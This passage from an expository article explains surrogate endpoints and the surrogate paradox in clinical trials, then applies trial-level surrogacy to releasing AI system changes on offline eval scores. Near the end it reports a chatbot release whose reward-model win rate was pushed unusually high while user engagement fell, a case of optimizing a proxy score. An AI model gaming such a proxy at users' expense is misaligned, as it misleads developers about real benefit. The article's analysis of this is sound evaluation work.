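|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | Low-protein diet | 584 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| DAPA-CKD | Dapagliflozin | 4,041 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| ALTITUDE | Aliskiren | 8,150 | 0.00 | 3.88 |

With b learned from ALTITUDE, the cautious method gave the surrogate no weight and predicted no effect, so it missed what was probably a real benefit. The other method predicted more than twice the observed effect, with a standard error of 8.4. The example is also easy, because the surrogate is the same measurement as the outcome, taken six months earlier. Dividing a nonzero prediction by its b gives about 1.67 for the diet's effect on the 18-month change. Using that figure as the two-year effect would have been more accurate than any of the six predictions.

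The method alone does not rule out the surrogate paradox, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 0.1 on average and lowers the outcome by 0.1 on average, and the individual effects have a covariance of 0.5. Then E[DG] = −0.01 + 0.5 = 0.49, so the surrogate helps predict who gains and who loses, even though the average effects have opposite signs. The paper gives further conditions that exclude this case.

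### What each method assumes about a new treatment

| Method | What it assumes about the new treatment |
|---|---|
| Conditions of Wu and colleagues | It does no harm on average at any given surrogate value, and better values still go with better outcomes in at least one arm |
| Bound for a strong binary surrogate | It affects the outcome only through the surrogate, whose effect on the outcome is known |
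| Resilience measures of Hsiao and colleagues | The curves differ from the earlier ones by a random amount whose typical size the analyst chooses |
| Surrogate index | It affects the outcome only through the measured short-term outcomes, which predict the long-term one as before |
| Worst-case method of Liu and colleagues | People with the same baseline characteristics respond as they did in the earlier trial |

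The last assumption is doubtful in the kidney example, since we have little reason to expect patients on a very-low-protein diet to respond like patients on aliskiren. The worst-case method allows for what we cannot learn from the earlier trial about its own patients, but not for side effects that only the new treatment has.

For example, the two drugs compared earlier in Pearl's model have the same effect on the surrogate, but the old one has a direct effect of 0.1 on the outcome and the new one has a direct effect of −0.8. The old drug passes all of Wu and colleagues' conditions. A surrogate index built from data on untreated people predicts that the new drug will raise the outcome by 0.5, but the drug lowers it by 0.3.

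Only the resilience measures allow for a direct effect that differs from the one in the earlier study. The resilience probability is about 0.1% if the analyst lets the treated curve shift with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 16% if the standard deviation is 0.6. To choose between these figures, the analyst needs to know how much direct effects usually vary from one drug to the next, which a study of one drug cannot show.

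## Judging the risk from many earlier trials

Trials of many drugs can show how much direct effects vary between drugs. Each trial that measured both the surrogate S and the true outcome Y gives two numbers, the treatment's effect on S and its effect on Y. Statisticians can plot each trial as a point and check how well the effect on S predicts the effect on Y.

### Predicting for patients and predicting for treatments

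Individual-level surrogacy means that, within a trial, patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. Trial-level surrogacy means that, across trials, the size of a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts the size of its effect on the outcome. A surrogate can have individual-level surrogacy without trial-level surrogacy.

Many women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If no invasive tumour is left by the time of surgery, doctors call this a pathological complete response. In their 2022 paper, Buyse and colleagues discuss a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Women with a complete response had relapses and other events at 0.44 times the rate of women without one. But the trial-level R-squared was only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), meaning that the treatments' effects on complete response accounted for only 3% of the variation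 in their effects on these events. How much a drug raised the rate of complete response was therefore almost no help in predicting how much it would delay relapse.

Confounding is one likely reason, since a tumour that disappears may have been less dangerous from the start. Buyse and colleagues think it matters more that doctors act on the surrogate. A woman who still has tumour at surgery may get stronger drugs afterwards. If those drugs work, women given the weaker first treatment are more likely to get an effective second one, and the difference in survival can disappear even when the surrogate is a cause of survival.

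Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a much better surrogate in a different group of breast cancer trials. These trials tested drugs given after surgery against tumours with high levels of the protein HER2. The trial-level R-squared was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) after the analysts left out one outlying trial.

Developers choosing between drugs need trial-level surrogacy, whereas individual-level surrogacy is what doctors need when deciding how to treat one patient. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level*, which grades surrogates in colorectal cancer, therefore gives up to eight points for trial-level association and at most two for individual-level association.

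### The two-level model

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out the model that most later work uses. Its first level describes the patients in trial i:

S = μᵢ + ΔSᵢ × A + noise
Y = νᵢ + ΔYᵢ × A + noise

Here ΔSᵢ and ΔYᵢ are the treatment's average causal effects in that trial. The two noise terms are correlated, and the square of their correlation is the individual-level R-squared.

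The second level models the pairs (ΔSᵢ, ΔYᵢ) across trials as draws from a two-dimensional normal distribution with means m_S and m_Y, standard deviations σ_S and σ_Y, and correlation ρ. In the simplest version, the trial-level R-squared is ρ². A fuller version also uses the average surrogate value in each trial's control group to predict ΔY.

Suppose a new trial measures only the surrogate and finds an effect of s. The model then predicts an effect on the outcome of

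m_Y + ρ(σ_Y/σ_S)(s − m_S)

with a standard deviation of σ_Y√(1 − ρ²) around that prediction.

This scatter around the line can come from variation in treatments' direct effects on the outcome, as in Pearl's linear model. Suppose each unit of the surrogate adds 0.5 to the outcome, whatever the treatment. Suppose also that treatments' effects on the surrogate have a standard deviation of 1, and that their direct effects vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.375. The variance of ΔY is then 0.25 + 0.14 = 0.39. The surrogate accounts for 0.25 of the 0.39, so R-squared is 0.64 and ρ is 0.8. An analyst with one earlier study has to guess how much the direct effects vary.

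Buyse and colleagues tried the model on four trials in advanced ovarian cancer, with time to progression as the surrogate for survival. Four trials were too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. R-squared was about 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level. They concluded that time to progression could replace survival, although this would save little time because most patients died within a year of progression.

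Their other example was a trial in age-related macular degeneration, with vision at six months as the surrogate for vision at one year. Across 36 centres, the trial-level R-squared was 0.69 and the individual-level R-squared was 0.48. They judged these values too low, even though the surrogate was the same measurement taken earlier.

The risk of the surrogate paradox depends on the position of the regression line as well as the scatter around it, so a high R-squared does not exclude the paradox. If the treatment effects on the surrogate (ΔS) and the true outcome (ΔY) satisfy ΔY = −0.4 + 0.8 × ΔS in every trial, R-squared is 1, but any treatment that raises the surrogate by less than 0.5 lowers the outcome.

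### The surrogate threshold effect

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure that depends on both. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the 95% prediction interval for the effect on the outcome lies entirely above zero.

In the numerical example, suppose the average effects are zero. The prediction interval for a treatment with surrogate effect s is 0.5s ± 1.96 × 0.375, so the threshold is 1.47. A treatment that raises the surrogate by 1 has a predicted benefit of 0.5, but the interval runs from −0.24 to 1.24.

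*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) calculated the threshold from 20 trials. To predict longer survival, a drug had to cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7% in early disease, or the rate of progression or death by at least 14% in advanced disease. Both figures apply only if the new trial measures the effect on the surrogate exactly. In practice, the whole confidence interval for that effect has to exceed the threshold.

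The figure for advanced disease depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients in which the treatment worked extremely well. Without that trial, the correlation between the two effects fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and the required reduction rose from 14% to 23%. The investigators found nothing wrong with the trial, so they kept it in the analysis.

A later meta-analysis of 22 trials in advanced colorectal cancer found a trial-level R-squared of 0.46, compared with 0.98 in the original ten trials. In 2022, Buyse and colleagues linked the fall to the arrival of better drugs for patients whose cancer had progressed. A threshold can therefore become outdated even when the surrogate and the disease stay the same.

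### The chance that the two effects have opposite signs

*Surrogacy marker paradox measures in meta-analytic settings* (Elliott, Conlon and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of model to calculate the probability that a treatment moves the surrogate and the outcome in opposite directions. The calculation is simplest when the average effects on both are zero, so that treatments are as likely to do harm as good.

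Rescale both effects to have a standard deviation of 1. Then

ΔY = ρ × ΔS + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of ΔS. Plot ΔS on the horizontal axis and Z on the vertical one. The points scatter equally in every direction from the origin. ΔS changes sign at the vertical axis, and ΔY changes sign at another line through the origin, at an angle of arccos(ρ) to that axis. The two effects have opposite signs in the two wedges between these lines. Each wedge takes up arccos(ρ) of the full circle of 2π, so

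P(opposite signs) = arccos(ρ)/π

With ρ = 0.8, or a trial-level R-squared of 0.64, the effects on the surrogate and the true outcome have opposite signs for 20.5% of treatments. Among treatments that improve the surrogate, the chance of harm is also 20.5%. To bring it below 5%, R-squared would have to exceed about 0.975.

But many of these reversals are small. With ρ = 0.8, only about 6% of the treatments that improve the surrogate worsen the outcome by more than half a standard deviation.

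The probability changes a good deal when the average effects are not zero. The table shows four cases that Shafie Khorassani and colleagues calculated. The standard deviation of each effect is 1, except for the effect on Y in the third row, where it is 0.71.

| Mean effect on S | Mean effect on Y | ρ | Opposite signs | S improves but Y worsens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 12.6% | 6.3% |
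| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 14.2% | 0.3% |

In the first row, the means are so close to zero that they barely reduce the probability of reversal from the 14.4% that the formula gives for ρ = 0.9. In the second row, the surrogate is poor, but reversals are very rare because nearly every treatment works. A low probability of reversal may therefore reflect a field's record of success more than the quality of its surrogate. In the last row, almost all the reversals involve treatments that worsen the surrogate but help patients, so the main danger is that developers will abandon a useful drug.

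Once the surrogate result of a new trial is known, a different probability is more useful:

P(ΔY < 0 | ΔS = s) = Φ(−predicted effect / standard deviation of the prediction)

where Φ(x) is again the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. In the example with direct effects, the risk of harm is 25% for a treatment that raises the surrogate by 0.5, 9% for one that raises it by 1, and 0.4% for one that raises it by 2. Elliott and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable risk to the surrogate effect a treatment would need. If the acceptable risk is 2.5% and the new trial measures the surrogate effect exactly, the answer is the surrogate threshold effect.

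### How chance can make a surrogate look good

A trial only estimates the effects of treatment on the surrogate and the true outcome, and the errors in the two estimates are related. Suppose that, by chance, more of the women who will develop late-stage cancer end up in the screening arm of a trial. That arm will have more late-stage cancers and more cancer deaths, even if screening has no effect.

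In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten trials, each with 20,000 people per arm, in which screening had no effect on either late-stage cancer or deaths. For each set, they fitted a line to the estimated effects as if these were exact, as several published analyses had done. The fitted lines had an average slope of 0.93, and the association was statistically significant in 94% of the sets. The link between late-stage cancer and death in individuals had made late-stage cancer look like a trial-level surrogate for death.

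When some trials had real effects but the effects on late-stage cancer and on deaths were unrelated, the false-positive rate was 17%. It fell to 7% with 100,000 people per arm. Giving larger trials more weight would not have helped, because the trials in each set were all the same size.

The full version of the two-level model addresses this problem by including the estimation error. Its results are often much less certain. In the ovarian cancer data, the simple method gave a trial-level R-squared of 0.94 with a standard error of 0.017, while the full model gave 0.95 with a standard error of 0.098.

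The fuller model also needs many trials that differ from one another. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues with little variation between trials, the fitting procedure reached a solution in 98% of runs with 50 trials but in only 44% of runs with ten. Few diseases have 50 comparable trials, so researchers often use hospitals as the units instead. But hospitals in the same trial all test the same treatment, so comparing them cannot show how much direct effects vary between drugs.

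### Patient characteristics, flexible curves and thousands of markers

The risk of a reversal may differ between groups of patients, and a new trial may enrol a different mix. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues therefore extended the model in 2023 so that the two effects can depend on characteristics such as age and sex. In one version these characteristics have the same influence in every trial, and in the other their influence varies.

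The extension needs a lot of data. In one simulated group, the effects on the surrogate and the true outcome had an 85% chance of having the same sign. The average estimate of this chance was off by four or five percentage points with 30 earlier trials, and by two or three with 100. Some of the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 84% of the time. With 30 small trials, estimates of how large the surrogate effect must be to make harm unlikely were almost useless.

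They also applied the method to a glaucoma trial with 607 patients at 14 centres, using eye pressure at 18 months as the surrogate for eye pressure at eight years. In a model where the effect of sex could vary between centres, the estimated chance of agreement in a new trial was 93% for women (95% interval 71% to over 99%) and 86% for men (64% to 97%). The intervals overlap so much that the difference may not be real.

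*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* drops the assumption that the surrogate and outcome follow a joint normal distribution. It calculates the resilience probability described earlier for a single study. The analyst no longer has to guess how much the curves of outcome against surrogate value vary, because the method estimates this from the completed trials.

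The next table compares the average estimates from this method with those from the method of Elliott and colleagues, in six simulated settings with ten earlier trials and 100 patients per arm.

| True chance of harm | Flexible curves | Elliott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | 56.8% | 46.7% |
| 77.0% | 75.7% | 36.7% |
| 50.7% | 48.1% | 48.6% |
| 2.9% | 3.4% | 19.4% |
| 7.8% | 8.2% | 37.5% |
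| 0% | 1.0% | 19.3% |

The comparison favours the newer method, because the simulated trials were generated from the kind of random curves it assumes and violated the older method's assumptions. Individual estimates also varied widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in the three high-risk settings.

That imprecision can be serious, as the paper's real example shows. The example is a schizophrenia trial that compared risperidone with haloperidol, with each of 28 psychiatrists treated as a separate study. The surrogate is an 18-item symptom scale, and the true outcome is a 30-item one. The estimated chance of harm was 15% for a psychiatrist whose patients showed opposite effects on the two scales, and 2% for one whose patients improved on both. The paper presents this difference as evidence that the method can distinguish the two situations, but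 both estimates have standard errors above 30 percentage points. Some psychiatrists also treated as few as six patients per arm, so the opposite effects may have been due to chance.

Modern trials can measure the activity of thousands of genes, any of which might be a surrogate. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* screens them using the rank-based measure described earlier, the chance that a treated person has a higher value than an untreated one. For each gene in each trial, it calculates the difference between this chance for the outcome and this chance for the gene. It averages the differences across trials, keeps the genes whose average is reliably close to zero, and combines them into a weighted score. The paper recommends testing the score on data that weren't used to choose the genes, because the best results among thousands of genes will be partly due to luck.

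Reversals can still occur when the average gap is zero. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 between trials, it will usually lie between −0.2 and 0.2 in a new trial. With a chance of 60% for the surrogate, the chance for the outcome would then usually lie between 40% and 80%, and 40% would mean harm. The paper therefore recommends reporting the range expected in a new trial as well as the average.

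The method was applied to gene activity as a surrogate for the antibody response to influenza vaccines. On older data sets with few markers, its results agreed closely with those of the two-level model. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2025) instead extends the two-level model to complex surrogates by using surrogate indices.

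### How often approved surrogates fail

Many surrogates in use have no trial-level analysis. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, reports on a study by Wallach and colleagues of 37 surrogates used as primary outcomes in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the researchers found no meta-analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on a clinical outcome. The meta-analyses of the other 15 included R-squared values for 59 surrogate-outcome pairings, only ten of which had high-strength evidence.

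Cancer surrogates have received more study, with mixed results. According to Buyse and colleagues, disease-free or relapse-free survival is a good surrogate for overall survival after surgery for colon cancer, gastric cancer and melanoma. But tumour response and progression-free survival have failed as surrogates in most of the advanced solid tumours studied with patient-level data. Yet response rate is now the most common basis for approving cancer drugs in the United States. In rectal cancer, a 2025 meta-analysis covered by Targeted Oncology found no trial-level correlation between complete response before surgery and survival.

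Accelerated approvals give a more direct test, because manufacturers must follow them with confirmatory trials. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had still converted 63% to regular approval, often because the drug improved another surrogate.

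These figures do not mean that the surrogate paradox occurred in the other 57%. Some confirmatory trials were unfinished, and others were too small to detect a modest benefit. Patients in control groups also often switch to the new drug, which makes a survival benefit harder to detect. A drug that has no effect on survival still costs money and causes side effects, but that is a different failure from shortening lives, and a low trial-level R-squared doesn't distinguish between the two.

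Evidence of actual harm is rarer. One example is the BELLINI trial, published in 2020, which tested the leukaemia drug venetoclax in 291 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Adding venetoclax to standard treatment cut the rate of progression or death by 37%, but patients on venetoclax died at about twice the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 3.95). Infections caused many of the deaths. With longer follow-up, the gap narrowed until chance could explain it, so the trial, which was designed around the surrogate, did not clearly establish whether the drug shortened lives.

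### Applying old trials to a new class of drug

Despite these problems, VanderWeele considered the use of many trials the most promising way to evaluate a surrogate. Its main advantage is that randomisation protects the estimated effects on both the surrogate and the outcome from confounding in every trial. Analysts don't have to measure the common causes of S and Y, rule out direct effects or assume that the treatment shifts the surrogate upwards in every group. The measured effect on the outcome already includes whatever the treatment does by any of these routes. Chen and colleagues' invented antiarrhythmic drug, for instance, would appear on the plot as a point with a positive effect on the surrogate and a negative effect on survival.

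Randomisation within each trial doesn't prevent confounding in the line fitted across trials, because the size of a treatment's effect on the surrogate isn't randomly assigned. Trials with large effects may also differ in their patients, their doses or the care available afterwards. Predicting the effect of a new treatment also assumes that the treatment resembles a random draw from those already tested. Buyse and colleagues called this assumption a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology.

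The colorectal cancer thresholds came from trials of chemotherapy, and Buyse and colleagues warned that they might not hold for newer antibodies that attack tumours in a different way. They suggested checking the results against trials of those antibodies. They also thought it desirable to validate a surrogate in trials of several treatments that differ in efficacy, though they admitted that this is a very demanding standard.

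Torcetrapib's risk would have been hard to judge even with many earlier trials. The relation between LDL cholesterol and cardiovascular events in trials of other drugs predicted a modest benefit from torcetrapib. The scatter around that relation reflected the side effects of those drugs, which did not include torcetrapib's effect on the adrenal glands.

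## Deciding on a change to an AI system from test scores alone

Developers of AI systems often have to judge a change before they know how it affects users. A team that runs a customer-support chatbot may want to try a new prompt, a different model or an extra training step every week. It can score each new version on a fixed set of test questions within hours. To find out how a version affects users, it has to run an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, report that each test takes seven days for a conversational assistant at Meta, and that teams there want to compare more versions than they can test.

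In the notation used so far, A is the change, S is the score on the test set, and Y is what happens to users, such as whether the chatbot solved their problem. The surrogate paradox would occur if a new prompt raised a normally informative score but left users worse off.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the methods of medical meta-analysis to this problem. It treats each past change as a clinical trial, with an effect ΔS on the score and an effect ΔY on users. A score can replace an A/B test only if ΔS predicts ΔY across changes, a condition called trial-level surrogacy.

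### Four kinds of validity

A developer who calls a test set "valid" may mean any of four things.

| Level | Question | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Do the scores of individual answers match human ratings? | Automatic and human ratings of the same answers |
| Cross-system | Does the test set rank different models as people rank them? | Benchmark results and human preferences |
| Unit | Does a change affect users only through the surrogate? | S and Y measured in the same people |
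| Trial | Do effects on the score predict effects on users? | Past changes with both a score and an A/B test |

Developers mostly check the first two. For example, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a language model that rated short explanations of why a service was recommending a title. The paper calls agreement between such ratings and human ones necessary but not sufficient for a benefit to users. In a later five-week A/B test, the explanations led to 0.3% more sessions in which people found something to watch. This is evidence that the explanations help, but a single change gives only one pair of effects, on the ratings and on users, so it can't show whether higher ratings generally mean larger benefits.

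Unit-level validity is Prentice's criterion, a looser form of which is called individual-level surrogacy. Schultzberg proves that it can hold without trial-level surrogacy, and that trial-level surrogacy can hold without it. Suppose that every change raises the score S by one or two points and affects the user outcome Y only through S. Suppose also that half of all changes raise Y by one point and half lower it by one point, independently of how much they raise S. If a change raises S by two and Y by one, each point of S adds 0.5 to Y. If it raises S by two and lowers Y by one, each point of S lowers Y by 0.5. Prentice's criterion holds for every change, yet half of the changes do harm, whether they raise S by one point or two.

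Conversely, Prentice's criterion can fail even when a change's effect on the score S perfectly predicts its effect on the user outcome Y. Suppose each change adds the same amount to S as to Y, and the two have separate noise. S is then only a noisy measure of what the change did, so knowing which version a user had helps to predict Y even when S is known.

In a clinical trial, investigators could notice that S and Y were negatively related, because they measure both in the same patients. Developers usually can't, because they don't have both measurements for any one user. They measure S on the system's answers to stored questions and Y on the behavior of live users in an A/B test.

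### A rule for releasing, rejecting or testing a change

Schultzberg's rule depends on the chance that a change's effect on users has the wrong sign. The team first chooses the largest risk it will accept, α. Then it does one of three things:

- It releases the change if the chance that ΔY is zero or negative is at most α.
- It rejects the change if the chance that ΔY is positive is at most α.
- Otherwise it runs an A/B test.

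To calculate these chances, Schultzberg assumes that the pairs (ΔS, ΔY) follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, as in the medical meta-analyses, with means m, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ. The team observes a score gain x, which differs from the true ΔS by sampling noise with standard deviation e, because the test set is finite. The predicted effect on users is then

m_Y + k(x − m_S), where k = ρσ_Sσ_Y/(σ_S² + e²)

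and the standard deviation around that prediction is √(σ_Y² − kρσ_Sσ_Y). Noisier scores make k smaller, which pulls the prediction back towards the average change.

Schultzberg's example uses invented figures for a customer-support agent. The score is the percentage of test replies that resolve the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The outcome is the percentage of real problems that the agent resolves without passing the customer to a person or having the customer return within seven days. The average change raises the score by 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and the outcome by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The trial-level R-squared is 0.6, so ρ is about 0.77, and e is one point. These values give k = 0.093 and a standard deviation of 0.216 around the prediction.

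With these figures, a change that raises the score by one point has a 33% chance of harming users. The risk is 19% for a gain of two points and 4% for a gain of four. To bring it down to 10%, the predicted effect must be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277, which requires a score gain of

0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05)/0.093 = 2.94 points

The same calculation for rejections gives a threshold of −3.02 points. The team therefore releases changes that gain more than 2.94 points (14% of changes), rejects those that lose more than 3.02 (6%), and runs A/B tests on the remaining 80%. Only about 5% of the released changes do harm, because the risk is 10% at the release threshold and lower above it.

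The release threshold is the surrogate threshold effect from cancer research, adjusted for noise in the score. Schultzberg's figures for a 10% risk show that this threshold depends heavily on R-squared.

| Trial-level R-squared | Release above | Changes released | Changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% |

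Even with an R-squared of 0.9, more than half of all changes need an A/B test, because many have effects close to zero and no score can be used to reliably distinguish a tiny benefit from a tiny harm. A larger test set also helps a little, since halving the noise in the score lowers the threshold from 2.94 points to 2.36.

### Estimating the relationship from past changes

A real team doesn't know these averages and correlations, so it has to estimate them from its own record of past changes. Noise distorts that record. In the support-agent example, a typical A/B test measures the effect on users with a standard error of 0.3 points, as large as the standard deviation of the true effects. Noise therefore makes up half the variance of the measured effects on users. It also makes up a fifth of the variance of the measured effects on the score. The apparent R-squared is

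0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

A team that trusted this figure might discard a useful test set. The team can correct it by subtracting the noise variance, which it knows from the standard errors, from the variance of each set of measured effects. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13, and the corrected estimate averaged 0.53.

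Noise can also make a score look too good if the errors in the two effects are correlated, as they were in the cancer-screening simulations of Long and colleagues. A test set and an A/B test normally share no data, so this problem arises mainly when developers compute the score from the same conversations as the user outcome. When Schultzberg gave the two errors a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R-squared rose from about 0.6 to 0.98, and 11.6% of released changes did harm, above the 10% limit.

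A short record of past changes is also risky. With a 5% limit on harmful releases and 100 past changes, 3.3% of releases did harm on average, but the share exceeded the limit in 20% of the simulated records. With 400 past changes, that fell to 6%, but few teams have made that many changes of the same kind.

### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. The analysis used 183 pairs of headlines, one pair from each experiment. A language model rated each headline from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

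The corrected R-squared was 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the low value, since it would have lowered the apparent R-squared by only about a third. With a 10% risk, the release threshold was 134 points. No headline can gain more than 100 points, so under the rule no change was released and every change went to an A/B test.

This example is poor evidence against test scores in general, because the score measured informativeness and the outcome was clicks. A headline that holds back the point of the story may get more clicks because it is less informative. The example does show that the rule blocks every release when the score predicts little. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive but substituted a language model's responses for those of readers. The raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers, but calibrating them against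 human data closed the gap.

### Pooling unlike changes

Schultzberg shows that combining different kinds of changes in one analysis, such as new prompts, new models and new search tools, can create a relationship between the test score and the user outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. A team with few past changes may be tempted to combine them. Suppose that minor changes lower both the score and the user outcome by three points on average, while major changes raise both by three. Within each kind, the two effects are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The R-squared is then zero within each kind but 0.81 for all the changes together, because the score only shows whether a change was minor or major, which the team already knows.

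In a more realistic simulation, one kind of change had an R-squared of 0.72, the other had 0.02, and the pooled data had 0.27. A rule built from the pooled data with a 5% limit released 9.8% of the second kind of change, and 10.6% of those releases did harm. A rule built from the second kind alone would have sent all of them to an A/B test. Teams should therefore decide which changes belong together before they look at the results.

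Li and colleagues found a real case in which the relationship between score and outcome depended on the kind of change. They compared 489 pairs of versions of Meta's assistant, from 27 experiments. Their basic score came from a classifier that predicted whether a user would return within six hours, and the outcome was engagement over seven days. In one batch of experiments, 22 comparisons were between models from different capability tiers. In all 22, the effect on engagement was clear and the score difference had the wrong sign.

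The next eight experiments showed the same pattern. The score pointed clearly in the wrong direction in 31 of 35 comparisons between tiers, but in none of 78 comparisons within a tier. Many comparisons shared a control group, so the 31 failures are not independent, but the score was still not a consistent surrogate for changes of tier.

Before these experiments began, Li and colleagues had finalized a composite that combined the score with other information, including the tier. The composite made no wrong-direction calls, but it was not clearly better than the basic score within a tier, where they make most of the decisions they use it for. They use it to choose which versions to test first, and they base launch decisions on the A/B test.

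### Other comparisons of scores with effects on users

The most favourable results come from the bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of its agent for customers whose bank card has not arrived. Versions that failed fewer offline checks got better satisfaction ratings. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by 37 points, while a version that barely improved on the offline checks hardly raised satisfaction.

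But Gupta and colleagues compared every version with the same weak baseline, which could only look up help articles and hand customers to a person. Later versions could track deliveries and reissue cards, so the correlation may mostly reflect the advantage of having the right tools. In that case, the correlation would not help a team choose between two wordings of a prompt.

They also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions before any customer saw them. This selection can badly bias the estimate. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a team has tested only changes with above-average scores, and the noise correction subtracts more variance than the record contains. The estimated R-squared is 1, although the true value is 0.6.

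*A/B Agent* (2026) asked a language model to score proposed business strategies and compared the scores with the results of A/B tests. The correlation was 0.67, or an R-squared of 0.45. That is fairly strong, but most changes in the support-agent example would still need an A/B test.

Microsoft's results for programming tools are less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared five offline benchmarks with the online results of 20 candidate models that suggest edits to programmers. It analysed the project's two phases separately to avoid the pooling problem. None of the correlations was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, but with at most ten experiments in each phase, only a very strong correlation would have been.

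The Copilot tests also illustrate how a change can affect users without changing the test score. When Microsoft replaced only the model, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the old system. When it also changed how the editor handled and displayed suggestions, they dismissed 10% fewer. Both differences were only just statistically significant. A benchmark of the model alone would give the same score in both cases.

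### Choosing the online outcome

Whether a score is consistent also depends on which effect on users the team cares about. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports an experiment on the recommender system of the retailer OTTO, with about 26.5 million impressions. One offline score measured how many relevant items appeared among the system's top 20 suggestions. A higher score predicted more clicks but a lower conversion rate (how often people go on to buy). A team that cared only about conversion would therefore have tended to choose the worse system if it picked the one with the higher score.

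Sometimes the online outcome is the misleading measure. Hannah Li's *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives an invented example of two writing assistants. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on 30%. The new assistant also more often gives excellent answers to routine requests, which encourages people to ask for something harder next. Ninety users continue with each assistant, and 80 of those using the new one make a difficult request, compared with 10 of those using the old one.

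In this second round, the new assistant succeeds with 72% of requests and the old one with 83%. An A/B test that counted successes would favour the old assistant, even though the new one is at least as good at both kinds of request. If both had received the old assistant's second-round requests, the new one would have led by 88% to 83%. A fixed test set makes this comparison, so here the team should trust the test score or report the A/B results separately for routine and difficult requests.

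Engagement is a doubtful outcome for a similar reason. Li and colleagues warn that people may return to an assistant because its first answer was useful or because it wasn't.

### Random audits after release

A score that has been reliable for years can become unreliable when developers optimize for it too heavily. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight successive releases of a model behind the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of the offline scores was the win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model (a model trained to predict which answer people prefer) scored the new version's answer above the old one's. Seven of the eight releases raised engagement in A/B tests.

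The exception, version 12, had an unusually high win rate of 70.7% on user prompts. In the A/B test, the share of people who engaged hardly changed, and the amount of engagement among those who engaged fell by 2.9%. The win rate of only 43.7% on the company's internal prompts had been a warning sign. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep win rates below 65%.

They discovered the problem because they ran an A/B test on every version. A team that followed Schultzberg's rule would skip the test for the versions with the highest scores. In the support-agent example, it would learn the effect on users only for score gains between −3.02 and +2.94 points. Schultzberg proves that such data are compatible with any rate of harm among the released changes, so the team could see the same data whether 1% or 90% of them do harm.

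The remedy is a random audit, in which the team runs A/B tests on a random share of the changes that the rule would release without an A/B test. Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, true score gains beyond two points reduced the expected benefit to users, as might happen if developers had learned to raise the score without improving the product. Without audits, the team kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them did harm, against a limit of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

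Auditing 40% of releases revealed the problem in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods. The team then had to go back to testing everything, because no rule based on the score alone could bring the risk below 21%.

Audits use up some of the time the rule saves. In the support-agent example, the rule settles about 29 of 150 changes without an A/B test. Auditing 40% of the releases takes about eight tests, so the team saves about 21 tests out of 150.

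## Language-model judges, simulated users and reward models as surrogates

Many teams score the answers in a test set with an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another AI system's output. Human graders would be slower and more expensive. The judge's grade is a surrogate for the quality of the answer, and it can mislead even if good answers always help users.

### A judge's score is a proxy

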